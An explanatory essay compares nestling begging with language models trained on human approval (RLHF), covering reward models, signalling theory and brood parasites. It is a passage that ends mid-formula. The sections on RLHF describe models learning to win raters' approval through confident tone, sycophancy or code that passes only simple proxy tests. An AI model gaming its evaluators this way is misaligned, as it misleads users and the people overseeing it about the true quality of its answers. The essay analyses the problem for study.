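# Honest and manipulative signals to an evaluator: nestling begging and AI models trained on human approval

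## How nestlings beg and how models are trained on approval

Begging is the calling, stretching and gaping that dependent young use to solicit food from a caregiver. A parent bird returning to the nest with food has to choose which of several open mouths to feed, and the chicks' behaviour affects its choice.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People compare a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they preferred.

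Nestlings and AI models both send signals that can influence an evaluator, and the evaluator's response determines what happens to them. The evaluator may be a parent bird, a human rater, a chatbot user, or software that stands in for a rater or user. A parent responds by feeding the chick, whereas a rater's response changes the model itself.

### One visit to the nest

For *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026) filmed 24 broods of spotless starlings in nest boxes in central Spain. Each brood had four or five six-day-old chicks, fed by both parents. During the early-morning peak, each chick ate about every 17 minutes on average, but the gaps ranged from three seconds to more than three hours.

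The parent typically enters the box with prey in its bill, and the chicks gape, call and stretch. Researchers score the stretch from zero to four. At level one, a chick gapes with its neck bent and its body flat; at level two, it extends its neck; at level three, it raises its body off the nest floor; at level four, it stands fully stretched with its back vertical, sometimes flapping its wings. The parent puts the food into one chick's mouth, on average less than four seconds after entering. In 93.5% of visits, that was the only feeding. The parent stayed for about 16 seconds in all, and begging displays recorded in the laboratory lasted 13 seconds on average, so a good deal of begging probably continues after the food has gone.

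Starling parents favoured the chick that begged first, whatever its posture. Among chicks that started later, those that stretched higher were more likely to be fed. Heavier chicks and those sitting where the visiting parent tended to deliver food also did better.

Researchers disagree about how much the parent chooses which chick to feed. On one view, it responds passively to the nearest and strongest stimulus, so competition among the siblings determines who eats. On the other, it compares the chicks and allows for the advantage of a large body or a good position. *Passive and active parental food allocation in a songbird* (Parejo-Pulido, Pérez-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) looked for signs of each in small broods of pied flycatchers. Fathers fed chicks according to position and begging order, while mothers seemed to weigh a more complicated set of traits, including posture. Some parents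 also "prey-test" by placing the food in one mouth, withdrawing it and trying another before letting go. The paper suggests that the sexes may differ because of how much time each parent has.

### What the parent cannot see

Hunger depends on when a chick last ate and how much, neither of which a parent can tell by looking. A parent could in principle keep track of meals, but between its own feeding visits it is away foraging while its partner also feeds the chicks. Need is even harder to observe, because it is how much eating would improve a chick's fitness, meaning its prospects of surviving and breeding. Need depends partly on hunger, but a small or ill chick may gain more from the same caterpillar than an equally hungry chick that is larger and healthy.

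So the parent has to rely on what it can see and hear, and begging is an imperfect gauge even when no chick exaggerates. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido list temperature, past feeding experience, siblings and perceived predation risk among the factors that alter it.

A chick may also have a reason to exaggerate its hunger. Suppose one chick ate ten minutes ago and its sibling forty minutes ago, and the parent feeds whichever stretches higher. The first chick gets the food if it stretches as though it had waited longer. Exaggerating comes partly at the expense of relatives, which limits what the chick gains but doesn't remove the incentive. According to Fresneau and Müller (2018), in *Flexible communication within bird families*, selection favours offspring that demand more than it is best for their parents to give.

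If every chick begged at full stretch regardless of hunger, posture would carry no information, and parents would do at least as well feeding by some other rule. *Benefits of Extra Begging Fail to Compensate for Immunological Costs* describes how this could happen. If strong signals take too little effort to produce and parents prefer them, begging should escalate over the generations until the system may become unstable. Yet parents still respond to begging, and in the starling broods, the chicks that had waited longer started begging earlier and stretched higher. Biologists have spent decades trying to explain why begging remains informative.

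### RLHF step by step

After its first round of training, on large amounts of text, a language model only continues the text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". One such model wrote George W. Bush, followed by scraps of unrelated web text. A model with further training answered in two sentences and stopped.

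In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT using a three-step training method that became standard.

In the first, contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The result is the base policy, the model's distribution of answers before any training on a reward.

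In the second, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. To these pairs the team fitted a reward model: a second language model, altered so that it returns a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. The fitting rests on an assumption about how scores relate to choices,

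P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than the other should win about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

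In the third step the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person rates the answers at this stage. What the algorithm tries to maximise, on average over prompts and answers, is

r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ].

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model now gives to the answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability the base policy gave it. The second term penalises drift from the base policy, so an answer that has become much more probable needs a correspondingly higher score to offset the penalty. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β lets the model move a long way from its base policy to increase its reward, so the optimisation pressure is strong. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to guard against over-optimisation,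 in which the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped getting better. Developers can repeat the second and third steps with new comparisons, although most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT involved answers from the model of step one.

Since 2022, some developers have begun to skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the pairs of answers. Others replace the rater with an automatic check where one exists, as for many mathematical problems. Lambert accordingly treats RLHF as one component of a longer process. RLHF is still used, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers, while describing the aim of the later training as behaviour in line with a written constitution. The comparison with begging therefore applies to the part of a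 current model's training that relies on approval, and much less to the parts that rely on automatic checks.

### True value, human approval and predicted approval

In a video game, the reward can be the score on the screen. In RLHF, the reward comes from human judgement or a learned proxy for it, which is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the environment "partly social". *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that can therefore differ. One of its tasks, in which a model writes a short computer program, illustrates the distinction.

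| Quantity | Meaning in RLHF | In the programming task of Wen and colleagues | Nearest counterpart in the nest |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | What people would want after full inspection | The program passes every test, 34 on average | Which chick would gain most from the item |
| Human approval | What a rater with limited time accepts | A student's verdict within ten minutes | Which chick the parent feeds, within seconds |
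| Predicted approval | The score that stands in for the rater during training | The program passes the two simplest tests | None: the parent makes every decision itself |

Human approval differs from an answer's true value because people in a hurry take shortcuts. They overlook subtle errors and tend to approve answers that are assertive, long or sycophantic. Sycophantic answers agree with or praise the user when they should correct the user or express doubt. InstructGPT's training had another source of error, because the contractors had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the customer wanted.

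Predicted approval has these weaknesses too, and adds errors of its own. Figures from Ouyang and colleagues give some idea of the size of these problems. Two of their contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose ratings they had not been trained on about 70% of the time, so they were nearly as good as another contractor at predicting which answer a contractor would prefer.

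These figures are only partly reassuring. Two raters can agree on a wrong answer, so neither figure measures how far the ratings are from the answers' true value. Both figures also cover only the kinds of answer the raters saw. Step three pushes the language model towards whatever scores highest, which may include unusual answers that the reward model badly overrates.

### Selection, learning and training

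Begging and model answers both become suited to the evaluator because some process keeps whatever gets a response. Three processes do this, each in a different way.

Natural selection acts across generations. If chicks with an inherited tendency to stretch higher leave more descendants, the tendency becomes more common, though no individual chick has changed. Learning changes an individual during its lifetime. Science News' *Gimme, Gimme, Gimme!* describes how Hilla Kedar and colleagues fed hand-reared house sparrows only when they begged at a certain intensity. The chicks learned within a few hours which intensity got them fed, but their own young would not inherit the lesson. Gradient training, the procedure in step three of RLHF, changes a single model's parameters (its internal numbers) in many small steps, each in the direction that raises the score. The model may write several answers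 to a prompt, and the better ones may become more likely, but this happens within one model rather than through a population that breeds and dies.

The mathematics is closer than these descriptions suggest. The Price equation, an accounting identity from evolutionary biology, splits the change in the average of a trait θ into two parts:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ),

where w is relative fitness. If θ is how high a chick stretches at a given level of hunger, the covariance is the change that comes from high stretchers leaving more (or fewer) offspring than others. The remaining term covers changes in the trait between parent and offspring. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that as the variation in a population shrinks towards a single point, the covariance term turns into a step along a gradient, the same form of update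 that trains a neural network. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) notes that a standard equation for evolution under selection, published by Russell Lande in the 1970s, is already literally gradient ascent.

Nestlings and language models may still end up behaving differently. Frank explicitly presents the law as a mathematical structure rather than an empirical hypothesis, and it holds whatever w rewards. Fitness includes all of begging's effects on a bird's survival and reproduction, including those of the energy it burns and the predators it attracts, while a training score includes only the reward model's output and any penalties the developers have added.

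None of the three processes requires the signaller to intend anything, and neither do the terms "honest signal" and "manipulation" as used here. An honest signal varies with the hidden state the evaluator wants to know, so responding to it benefits the evaluator. Manipulation is raising the evaluator's response through something other than that state. A chick that has just eaten and stretches to its full height manipulates its parent in this sense, and so does a model whose wrong answer wins approval through its confident tone. A display can be partly honest and partly manipulative. If every chick stretched one level higher than its hunger warranted, the parent could still pick out the hungriest, at least until several reached the top of the scale.

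In a 1997 review, the biologists Rebecca Kilner and Rufus Johnstone asked whether begging rises with need, whether parents respond in proportion, and how much begging harms the chick. Much the same questions apply to trained models, with raters in place of parents. When does a signal stay informative even though the signaller would gain by exaggerating? When does it become manipulation? What can an evaluator do about it, when a parent has four seconds at the nest and a rater has ten minutes to review a program?

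## How far parent and offspring want the same thing

A parent bird and its chick both benefit if the chick survives, and the chick also benefits when its siblings survive, because they carry many of the same genes. In his 1974 paper *Parent-Offspring Conflict*, the American biologist Robert Trivers explained why their interests still differ. A parent is equally related to all its young, but a chick is more closely related to itself than to its siblings. Selection should therefore favour chicks that take more food than is in their parents' interest to give. Here, the amount of food a chick "wants" means the amount that would do most to spread its genes, whatever the chick feels.

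### Trivers's model

Let x be the amount of food one chick receives. The food raises that chick's fitness by B(x) and lowers the combined fitness of its siblings by C(x). These siblings may be nestmates that get less food, or chicks that would hatch in a later year, if feeding this chick leaves the parents with less energy to breed again.

The parent has passed half its genes to each chick, so a gain to one offsets an equal loss to another. It does best by maximising

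B(x) − C(x).

The chick counts its own gain in full, but a sibling's loss matters to it only in proportion to their relatedness r, the probability that the two share a given gene by descent. It does best by maximising

B(x) − rC(x).

Biologists use the term inclusive fitness for this way of counting, which weights effects on relatives by their relatedness, r. For full siblings r is 1/2, so a chick benefits from extra food until its siblings lose twice as much as it gains. The parent would stop giving it extra food once the siblings' loss equalled the chick's gain.

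Suppose B(x) = 2√x, so each unit of food helps the chick less than the one before, and C(x) = x, so each unit reduces its siblings' fitness by the same amount. A little more food then adds to the chick's fitness at a rate of 1/√x and subtracts from its siblings' at a rate of 1. The parent's optimum is one unit, where 1/√x = 1. The chick's is where 1/√x = r, or x = 1/r². A chick with full siblings (r = 1/2) wants four units, and one with half-siblings (r = 1/4) wants 16.

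| Whose optimum | Food x | Gain to the chick, B | Loss to siblings, C | Parent's total, B − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chick with full siblings (r = 1/2) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Chick with half-siblings (r = 1/4) | 16 | 8 | 16 | −8 |

Parent and chick agree about the first unit of food, which benefits both. With full siblings, they disagree about the food between one unit and four. Beyond four units they agree again, because the chick would lose more through its siblings than it gained for itself. The amount the chick wants, 1/r², grows without limit as r approaches zero. A chick unrelated to those who go hungry would want food until it was full, a limit the square-root curve doesn't include.

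The gap between the parent's optimum and the chick's depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra food falls. Suppose that beyond the first unit the benefit of a little more food halved with every additional tenth of a unit. A chick with full siblings would then want 1.1 units and one with half-siblings 1.2, so the disagreement with the parent would be small. Trivers's argument establishes the direction of the disagreement, but its size has to be measured in real birds.

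The model also predicts no disagreement when a chick is alone in the nest and its parents will never breed again, because C is then zero and both sides want the same amount. Conflict arises if the chick has nestmates or its parents may breed again, and lower relatedness makes it worse. Bird species differ widely in all these respects, so biologists can compare them to see whether begging differs too.

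### Honesty across 60 species

Caro, West and Griffin (2016), in *Sibling conflict and dishonest signaling in birds*, made this comparison for 60 species. They drew on 108 earlier studies, according to Oxford University's *Young birds less honest when competing against siblings*. They measured honesty as the correlation between how intensely chicks beg and their long-term need. The stronger the correlation, the better a parent can tell from the begging which chicks need food most.

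A correlation between need and begging can't detect exaggeration that all chicks share, since the neediest would still beg hardest. The study therefore tested something slightly different from Trivers's model, which concerns how much food a chick wants. Linking the two requires assuming that a stronger incentive to take food makes chicks in little need beg more like those in great need.

The results fitted the theory on all three counts. Begging was less honest in species whose chicks shared the nest with siblings, in species whose parents were likely to breed again, and in species whose parents were likely to die or "divorce" (both survive but take new partners). After a death or divorce, any later siblings will be half-siblings. The most honest species tended to be long-lived seabirds that keep one mate, such as albatrosses and shearwaters. Blackbirds and great tits, which have larger broods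 and often change partners, were among the least honest.

The effect of later broods is the most surprising, since those siblings don't exist yet and may never exist. Shana Caro's explanation, according to the university, is that parents saving resources for another brood may respond less to the current one. Chicks then have reason to compensate by exaggerating.

Bebbington and Kingma (2017), in *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals*, accepted the evidence on competition between siblings but rejected the evidence on relatedness. Their main objection was that divorce gives a chick no new reason to exaggerate. Both parents go on breeding after a divorce, so the chick gets two sets of half-siblings instead of one set of full siblings, and they argued that two sets at a relatedness of 1/4 are worth as much to the chick as one set at 1/2.

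Bebbington and Kingma then repeated the analysis without divorce, which had made up about half of the original estimate of how likely pairs were to split, on average. In 34 species both parents would probably survive to the next season, and in 29 they probably would not. Honesty did not differ detectably between the two groups (P = 0.787). They also found that species with short-lived pair bonds tend to have larger clutches, so competition within the nest might explain what looked like an effect of relatedness.

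Levin, Caro and colleagues (2019) replied in *Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness* that the argument about divorce counted some siblings twice. A chick's restraint should get credit only for the additional young it makes possible, not for all the young its parents later raise. Suppose a chick takes less food, which lets each parent pass a benefit b to later offspring. If the parents stay together, full siblings receive 2b, which is worth 2b × 1/2 = b to the chick. If they divorce, the same 2b goes to half-siblings and is worth 2b × 1/4 = b/2, so divorce halves the value of restraint.

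Levin and colleagues also built a model with two breeding seasons, in which chicks in the first season take a fraction f of their parents' resources and the parents spend the rest on the second. If d is the probability of divorce, the fraction that no alternative strategy can beat is

f* = 8 / (3(4 − d)).

Chicks take two-thirds of the resources when no pairs divorce and eight-ninths when every pair does. The model does not include signalling and uses the share a chick takes as a proxy for dishonesty.

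Levin and colleagues have the better argument about divorce. Divorced birds would have to raise twice as many young as before to cancel the effect, but the average increase in 15 species with suitable data was 37%. The original analysis also accounted for brood size, which weakens the suggestion that large clutches explain the result.

The data are less decisive. Both sides agree that a parent's death should reduce what a chick gains from restraint, yet the analysis of death alone found no significant effect. Levin and colleagues reply that the effects of death and divorce did not differ significantly in the original data, but that can happen even if one of the effects is zero. The null result also doesn't rule out a modest effect of death, because the estimate was imprecise (a difference of −0.026 with a standard error of 0.098). Levin and colleagues ran a further test on the 15 species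 that accounted for how divorce changed breeding success, and the effect of divorce and death on honesty only just reached significance (P = 0.048).

An older comparison, *Begging intensity of nestling birds varies with sibling relatedness* by Briskie, Naugler and Leech, found that chicks call more loudly in species whose nestmates are less closely related, for instance because females often mate outside the pair. Loudness is closer to what Trivers's model predicts, but measuring it reveals little about whether the hungriest chick calls loudest. So there is good evidence that competition among siblings makes begging less informative, but the evidence that low relatedness does so too is more disputed.

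### A cuckoo that sounds like a brood

Brood parasites are the extreme case, because they are unrelated to the parents that feed them. A female common cuckoo lays an egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler, and soon after hatching the young cuckoo pushes out the hosts' eggs or chicks. It then grows up as the only chick in the nest. None of the food it takes comes at the expense of its own relatives, so r is zero and in the model only satiation limits its demands.

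Reed warblers bring one cuckoo chick as much food as they would bring four chicks of their own. In *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls that mimic a brood* (1998), Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble investigated how the cuckoo gets so much.

The cuckoo chick's size alone did not explain how much the warblers fed it. The team tested this by replacing reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick, each about as big as a young cuckoo. The warblers fed these chicks much less than they fed a cuckoo, and about as much as they fed a single chick of their own.

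The team then compared the chicks' calls. A single reed warbler chick called about 0.3 times a second, and a whole brood up to about 3.6 times. Blackbird and thrush chicks called roughly once a second. The cuckoo chick called 5.6 times a second and sounded much like a nest full of hungry warblers.

The researchers put a loudspeaker beside a lone blackbird or thrush chick to test whether the calls themselves made the warblers feed more. When the loudspeaker played either cuckoo calls or the calls of a warbler brood, the warblers increased their feeding to the rate for a cuckoo. The researchers also played recordings at ordinary warbler nests to check that the birds weren't just responding to extra noise. The calls of one warbler chick had no effect, but those of a brood or a cuckoo increased feeding.

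Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*, asked what reed warblers normally learn from begging and how the cuckoo makes use of it. They altered the number of chicks in warbler nests, measured the chicks' begging and counted the parents' visits. The parents combined the sight of open mouths with the sound of calls, which together indicated the brood's need more accurately than either did alone.

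A cuckoo chick has only one mouth to show, which is a weak visual signal for the amount of food it needs, so it compensates by calling more. This may explain why a cuckoo that calls about one and a half times as fast as a brood gets no more food than the brood does. Kilner said in an interview with Sridhar (2017, *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*) that the team had wondered whether the cuckoo had a special trick for getting care. They concluded that cuckoos "just tap into the existing rules." Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo compensates visually instead, with bare patches of skin on its wings that look like the gapes of extra chicks.

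The cuckoo's call is manipulation in the sense used here, because it raises feeding by imitating several chicks when there is only one. The call is partly accurate about how much food the nest can use, since a cuckoo grows far larger than a warbler and needs much more. But Dearborn and Lichtenstein (2002), in *Begging Behaviour and Host Exploitation in Parasitic Cowbirds*, describe later work by Kilner and Davies in which cuckoos demanded more food relative to their daily energy use than the hosts' own chicks did. Even if the call accurately reflected the cuckoo's hunger, the warblers would gain nothing by answering it, since the chick carries none of their genes.

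Calling like a whole brood works well for a cuckoo chick, but ordinary chicks don't do it, partly because of shared genes and partly because of how parents use the calls. Rapid calling brings more food to the nest as a whole but doesn't determine which chick gets it. A warbler chick that called like four chicks would do all the extra work and might get only a quarter of the extra food, while a lone cuckoo gets all of it.

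Cuckoo begging calls don't make every bird bring more food. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played an hour of cuckoo calls at barn swallow nests in north-eastern China, where cuckoos mainly parasitise a species of reed warbler and only occasionally swallows. They expected the swallows to bring more food, but fathers made fewer visits than when the loudspeaker was silent, and so did mothers when the calls came from cuckoos that warblers had reared. The calls of swallow chicks had no consistent effect on the fathers, so the experiment can't explain why the cuckoo calls reduced visits. In other studies, cuckoo calls have increased feeding by red-winged blackbirds, and the calls of shiny cowbirds, another brood parasite, have increased feeding by great tits, which aren't among the cowbird's hosts.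 Many birds seem to bring more food when they hear more calling, but a call that increases feeding by one host may not work on another.

### Cowbirds that quieten when they are full

Cowbirds are brood parasites of the Americas, and their chicks usually grow up alongside the hosts' own. A cowbird chick is usually unrelated to its nestmates, though two cowbirds may be siblings if one female laid both eggs. When it takes food from unrelated chicks, they go hungry, but no relatives carrying its genes are harmed. Some models therefore predict that it will beg at a constant high level whether or not it has eaten. Great spotted cuckoo chicks in magpie nests beg roughly this way.

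Lichtenstein and Dearborn (2004), in *Begging and short-term need in cowbird nestlings*, tested the prediction with two pairs of species. In Argentina they studied shiny cowbirds in the nests of rufous-bellied thrushes, which are larger than the cowbirds. In Manitoba they studied brown-headed cowbirds in the nests of yellow warblers, which are much smaller than the cowbirds. They set up each nest with one cowbird and one host chick of about the same age.

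In one treatment the researchers hand-fed one chick until it would take no more. In another they kept it away from the nest without food for an hour. In a third they left both chicks alone. They filmed the nest after each treatment and scored begging on a scale similar to the one in the starling study.

| | Shiny cowbird with rufous-bellied thrush | Brown-headed cowbird with yellow warbler |
|---|---|---|
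| Cowbird's size beside its host | Smaller | Much larger |
| Did the cowbird beg less after a full meal? | Yes | Yes |
| Cowbird's begging at the same level of need | More intense than the host chick's | No significant difference |
| Parents' visits per hour after hand-feeding one chick | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| Parents' visits per hour after depriving one chick | 8.3 | 12.9 |
| Cowbird's share of the feedings | 37% | 61% |

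Both cowbirds begged much less after a full meal, as did their hosts. An hour without food made little difference to any of the four species, perhaps because the chicks were already hungry and begging close to their maximum. The evidence that begging tracks hunger therefore comes mainly from comparing full chicks with ordinary ones, but it is enough to rule out constant begging in these cowbirds.

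Shiny cowbirds begged harder than thrush chicks after every treatment, as expected if low relatedness encourages exaggeration. Dearborn and Lichtenstein, discussing an earlier presentation of this work, describe such begging as dishonest but still informative. A thrush that treated a shiny cowbird's posture as an honest signal would overestimate the chick's hunger, but would still be right that the chick was hungrier than it had been after a meal.

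Factors other than relatedness could also explain the difference. Thrush parents underfeed shiny cowbirds, which may leave the chicks in greater long-term need, and a small chick has to stretch further to reach the food. The brown-headed cowbird result is also limited evidence against exaggeration. With only 11 nests analysed, the experiment had a 96% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one at the thrush nests, but only a 36% chance of detecting a difference half that size.

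The screaming cowbird, a third species, lays almost exclusively in the nests of the bay-winged cowbird, which isn't a parasite. The chicks of the two species look nearly identical and weigh about the same, so the parasite has no size difference or odd appearance to overcome. In laboratory feeding experiments that Dearborn and Lichtenstein describe, its begging still depended on its hunger. The longer chicks of either species had gone without food, the sooner, harder and longer they begged.

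### Getting food to the nest and getting fed

Begging can influence how much food parents bring and which chick gets it, and the cowbird experiments separate these two effects. At both kinds of nest, parents made nearly twice as many visits when one chick was hungry as when one was full, whether the hungry chick was their own or a cowbird. A cowbird could therefore get its foster parents to fetch more food as effectively as their own chick could.

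When yellow warblers brought food, they fed whichever chick reached nearest to them, regardless of species. A cowbird and a warbler chick at the same distance were equally likely to be fed. The cowbird usually reached further because it was bigger, so much of its success at these nests came from its size and didn't require a misleading signal.

Thrush parents made it harder for a cowbird chick to get food. In a study that Dearborn and Lichtenstein review, Gabriela Lichtenstein compared nests that held a thrush and a shiny cowbird with nests that held a large thrush and a small one, to allow for the difference in size. When both chicks were thrushes, the one that reached higher got the food, and two that reached equally high had equal chances. When one was a cowbird, the thrush had the advantage if they reached equally high, and the cowbird had an equal chance only when it reached higher.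 Some parents put food into the cowbird's mouth and took it out again because their own chick had begun to beg. Cowbirds swallowed only 53.6% of the items they were offered, and the cowbird starved in 68.7% of the parasitised broods.

So a cowbird can beg harder than the hosts' chick, bring more food to the nest, and still starve. Lichtenstein and Dearborn suggest that the thrush chick may benefit from the cowbird's begging, because the thrush eats most of the extra food. Any such gain would rarely make up for the host egg that a female cowbird often removes when she lays her own. This discrimination by parents is one of several host defences, which also include rejecting parasitic eggs and chicks.

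Brown-headed cowbird chicks can benefit from sharing a nest with host chicks. Kilner told Sridhar that her later field experiments showed host chicks helping a cowbird attract more food, which would explain why cowbirds don't throw them out at hatching. A common cuckoo is so much larger than its hosts that it would probably starve if it had to share, so it has to attract a brood's worth of food on its own.

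### The limits of shared interest

A cowbird chick's begging tracks its hunger even though the chick is unrelated to its foster parents and, usually, to the other chicks, so relatedness can't be what keeps the begging informative. *Begging is an honest signal of hunger in a communally nesting bird* analysed nearly 2,500 feedings at ten nests of a non-parasitic species and also found that hungrier nestlings begged more intensely, even though the adults feeding them could be unrelated to them.

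Part of the explanation is that a full chick has little use for more food. Its benefit curve B flattens, so even a completely selfish chick wants less after a meal than before. Trivers's model can represent this by multiplying the benefit by the chick's need, n, so that B(x) = 2n√x. The parent then wants to give n² units, and a chick with full siblings wants 4n². Doubling the chick's need from 1 to 2 raises the parent's optimum from one unit to four and the chick's from four to 16.

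If every chick asked for what it wanted, the parent could divide each request by four and give exactly the right amount. So a signal can be perfectly informative even when parent and chick disagree about quantity. But dividing by four gives chicks a reason to exaggerate. The chick with a need of 1 can ask for 16 units, as though its need were 2, and receive the four it wanted. If other chicks inflate their requests in the same way, the parent has to discount them more heavily, which encourages further exaggeration.

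Nothing in the model stops this, because begging itself doesn't reduce a chick's fitness. Closer relatedness makes each round of exaggeration smaller, but full siblings still have a reason to exaggerate. The incentive disappears only if r is 1 or if feeding one chick takes nothing from any other. Shared interest can help explain why an albatross chick begs more honestly than a great tit, and why a shiny cowbird begs harder than a thrush. It doesn't explain why great tits haven't all ended up begging as hard as they can, or why a cowbird that has just eaten doesn't beg as though it hadn't. Such restraint requires that a large request bring less net benefit to a chick in little need than to one in great need. The explanation biologists have examined most closely is that begging itself reduces a chick's fitness.

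## What keeps a signal honest: costs and trade-offs

For decades, the leading explanation of honest signals was that they must burden the sender. Later models replaced that rule with a more general one, under which an honest signal need not burden the sender as long as a false one would bring no net benefit.

### The handicap principle

In 1975 the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's train is good evidence of the bird's quality because it is a burden. A weak male could not survive with a large train, so a peahen that prefers large trains ends up with a strong mate. Zahavi called such displays handicaps and later extended the idea to all animal communication as the handicap principle. Számadó, Zachar and Penn stress in *A general signalling theory* (2025) how far this departed from ordinary evolutionary thinking, in which traits evolve despite their costs. Zahavi held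 that signals evolve because of their costs, and that the waste itself makes a signal reliable.

The idea remained controversial until 1990, when the British biologist Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to support it. In one of Grafen's examples, a male's fitness is its mating success multiplied by its chance of survival, qᵃ, where a is the size of its display and q is its quality, a number between 0 and 1. Each extra unit of display cuts the chance of survival by a fifth for a male with a quality of 0.8, and by half for one with a quality of 0.5. Females respond only to the display, so a given size attracts them equally to either male, but the higher-quality male does best with a larger display because it loses less of its chance of survival. Females can therefore judge a male's quality from the size of its display. Grafen concluded that any signal of quality must be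 a handicap, and the principle became the usual textbook explanation.

Begging fits this pattern badly, because a chick advertises need rather than strength. A hungry chick has no obvious advantage at stretching and calling, and may tire sooner than a sated one, but it has more to gain from the food. Two 1991 models, by the British biologists John Maynard Smith and Charles Godfray, showed that this difference in benefit could keep begging honest even if begging cost every chick the same.

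### One chick and one meal

Maynard Smith called his model the Sir Philip Sidney game. Sidney, an Elizabethan statesman wounded at the battle of Zutphen, is said to have given his water flask to another soldier with the words "Thy necessity is yet greater than mine."

In a nest, the player with the flask is a parent holding one item of food, and the other player is a chick that is either hungry or sated. The chick begs or stays quiet. The parent has no other information about the chick's hunger, and it either gives the food or keeps it. Keeping the food improves the parent's own prospects, including its chances of raising more young.

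Suppose the food raises a hungry chick's fitness by 0.6 and a sated chick's by 0.2, and giving it away lowers the parent's fitness by 0.2. Parent and chick have a relatedness of r = 1/2, so each counts the other's gains and losses at half their value.

| | Hungry chick | Sated chick |
|---|---|---|
| Food's direct value to the chick | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Net value to the chick, after half the parent's loss | 0.5 | 0.1 |
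| Net value to the parent: half the chick's gain, minus 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Feeding a hungry chick benefits both the chick and its parent. Once the chick is full, their interests conflict, because the chick would still gain from food that the parent does better to keep.

If begging did not lower a chick's fitness, a sated chick would beg too. Suppose that begging lowers fitness by c, whether or not the parent responds, and that the parent feeds only chicks that beg. A hungry chick gains from begging if c is below 0.5, and a sated chick loses by it if c is above 0.1. When c is between 0.1 and 0.5, hungry chicks beg, sated chicks stay quiet, and the parent does best by feeding the ones that beg. Game theorists call this an equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

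If the food is worth a to a hungry chick and b to a sated one, and costs the parent d, the chick is honest when

a > c + rd > b,

and the parent wants to feed only hungry chicks when

a > d/r > b.

A begging signal stays honest only if it costs more than b − rd, which is what a sated chick would gain by begging successfully. In the example, this gain is 0.1.

In Godfray's model, a chick's condition can take any value within a range, the chick can beg at any intensity, and feeding it reduces what the parent can give to later young. At equilibrium, chicks in worse condition beg harder and receive more food.

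Trivers's model with square-root benefits shows how a cost can keep begging honest. The parent wants to give n² units of food to a chick with need n, and a chick with full siblings wants four times as much. At the parent's preferred amount, the chick would still gain 1/2 per unit from a small increase, after allowing for its siblings' loss. If the begging required for each unit also costs the chick 1/2, the gain disappears and the chick does best to ask for exactly what the parent wants to give.

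A chick with a need of 1 then begs for one unit, at a cost of 0.5, and its total is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. If it begged as though its need were 2, it would get four units, but its total would fall to 4 − 2 − 2 = 0. This cost prevents the runaway exaggeration that occurs in Trivers's model when begging has no cost.

### Honest begging that costs nothing

In these examples, honest chicks lose something by begging. One change to the game with one meal removes that loss. Suppose begging takes nothing from a hungry chick but takes 0.15 from a sated one. A hungry chick begs and gains 0.5. A sated chick would gain 0.1 from the food but lose 0.15 by begging, so it stays quiet. Begging is then perfectly honest, and no chick loses anything by it, because the only chicks that would lose something don't beg.

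| Cost of begging to a hungry chick | Cost to a sated chick | Sated chick's net gain from begging | Is begging honest? | What each honest beggar pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Yes | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No | – |
| 0 | 0.15 | −0.05 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No | – |

In the last case, hungry chicks lose a lot by begging, yet begging still isn't honest, because sated chicks can also gain more than they lose by it. So a cost to honest signallers is neither necessary for honesty nor enough to produce it. Honesty depends on the signalling trade-off, the balance of what a signaller gains and loses by signalling. Begging stays honest when hungry chicks do better by begging and sated chicks do better by staying silent.

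Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, had already constructed cost-free honest equilibria for both Grafen's and Godfray's games. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, worked out a general formula for all such equilibria. Let G(x) be a chick's gain from x units of food, after allowing for its siblings' loss, and let x* be the amount the parent wants to give. When the effects of food and begging on fitness simply add up, begging is honest if its effect on the chick's fitness is

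T = D(n) − G′(x*)(x − x*) − [½G″(x*) + ε](x − x*)² + …, with ε > 0.

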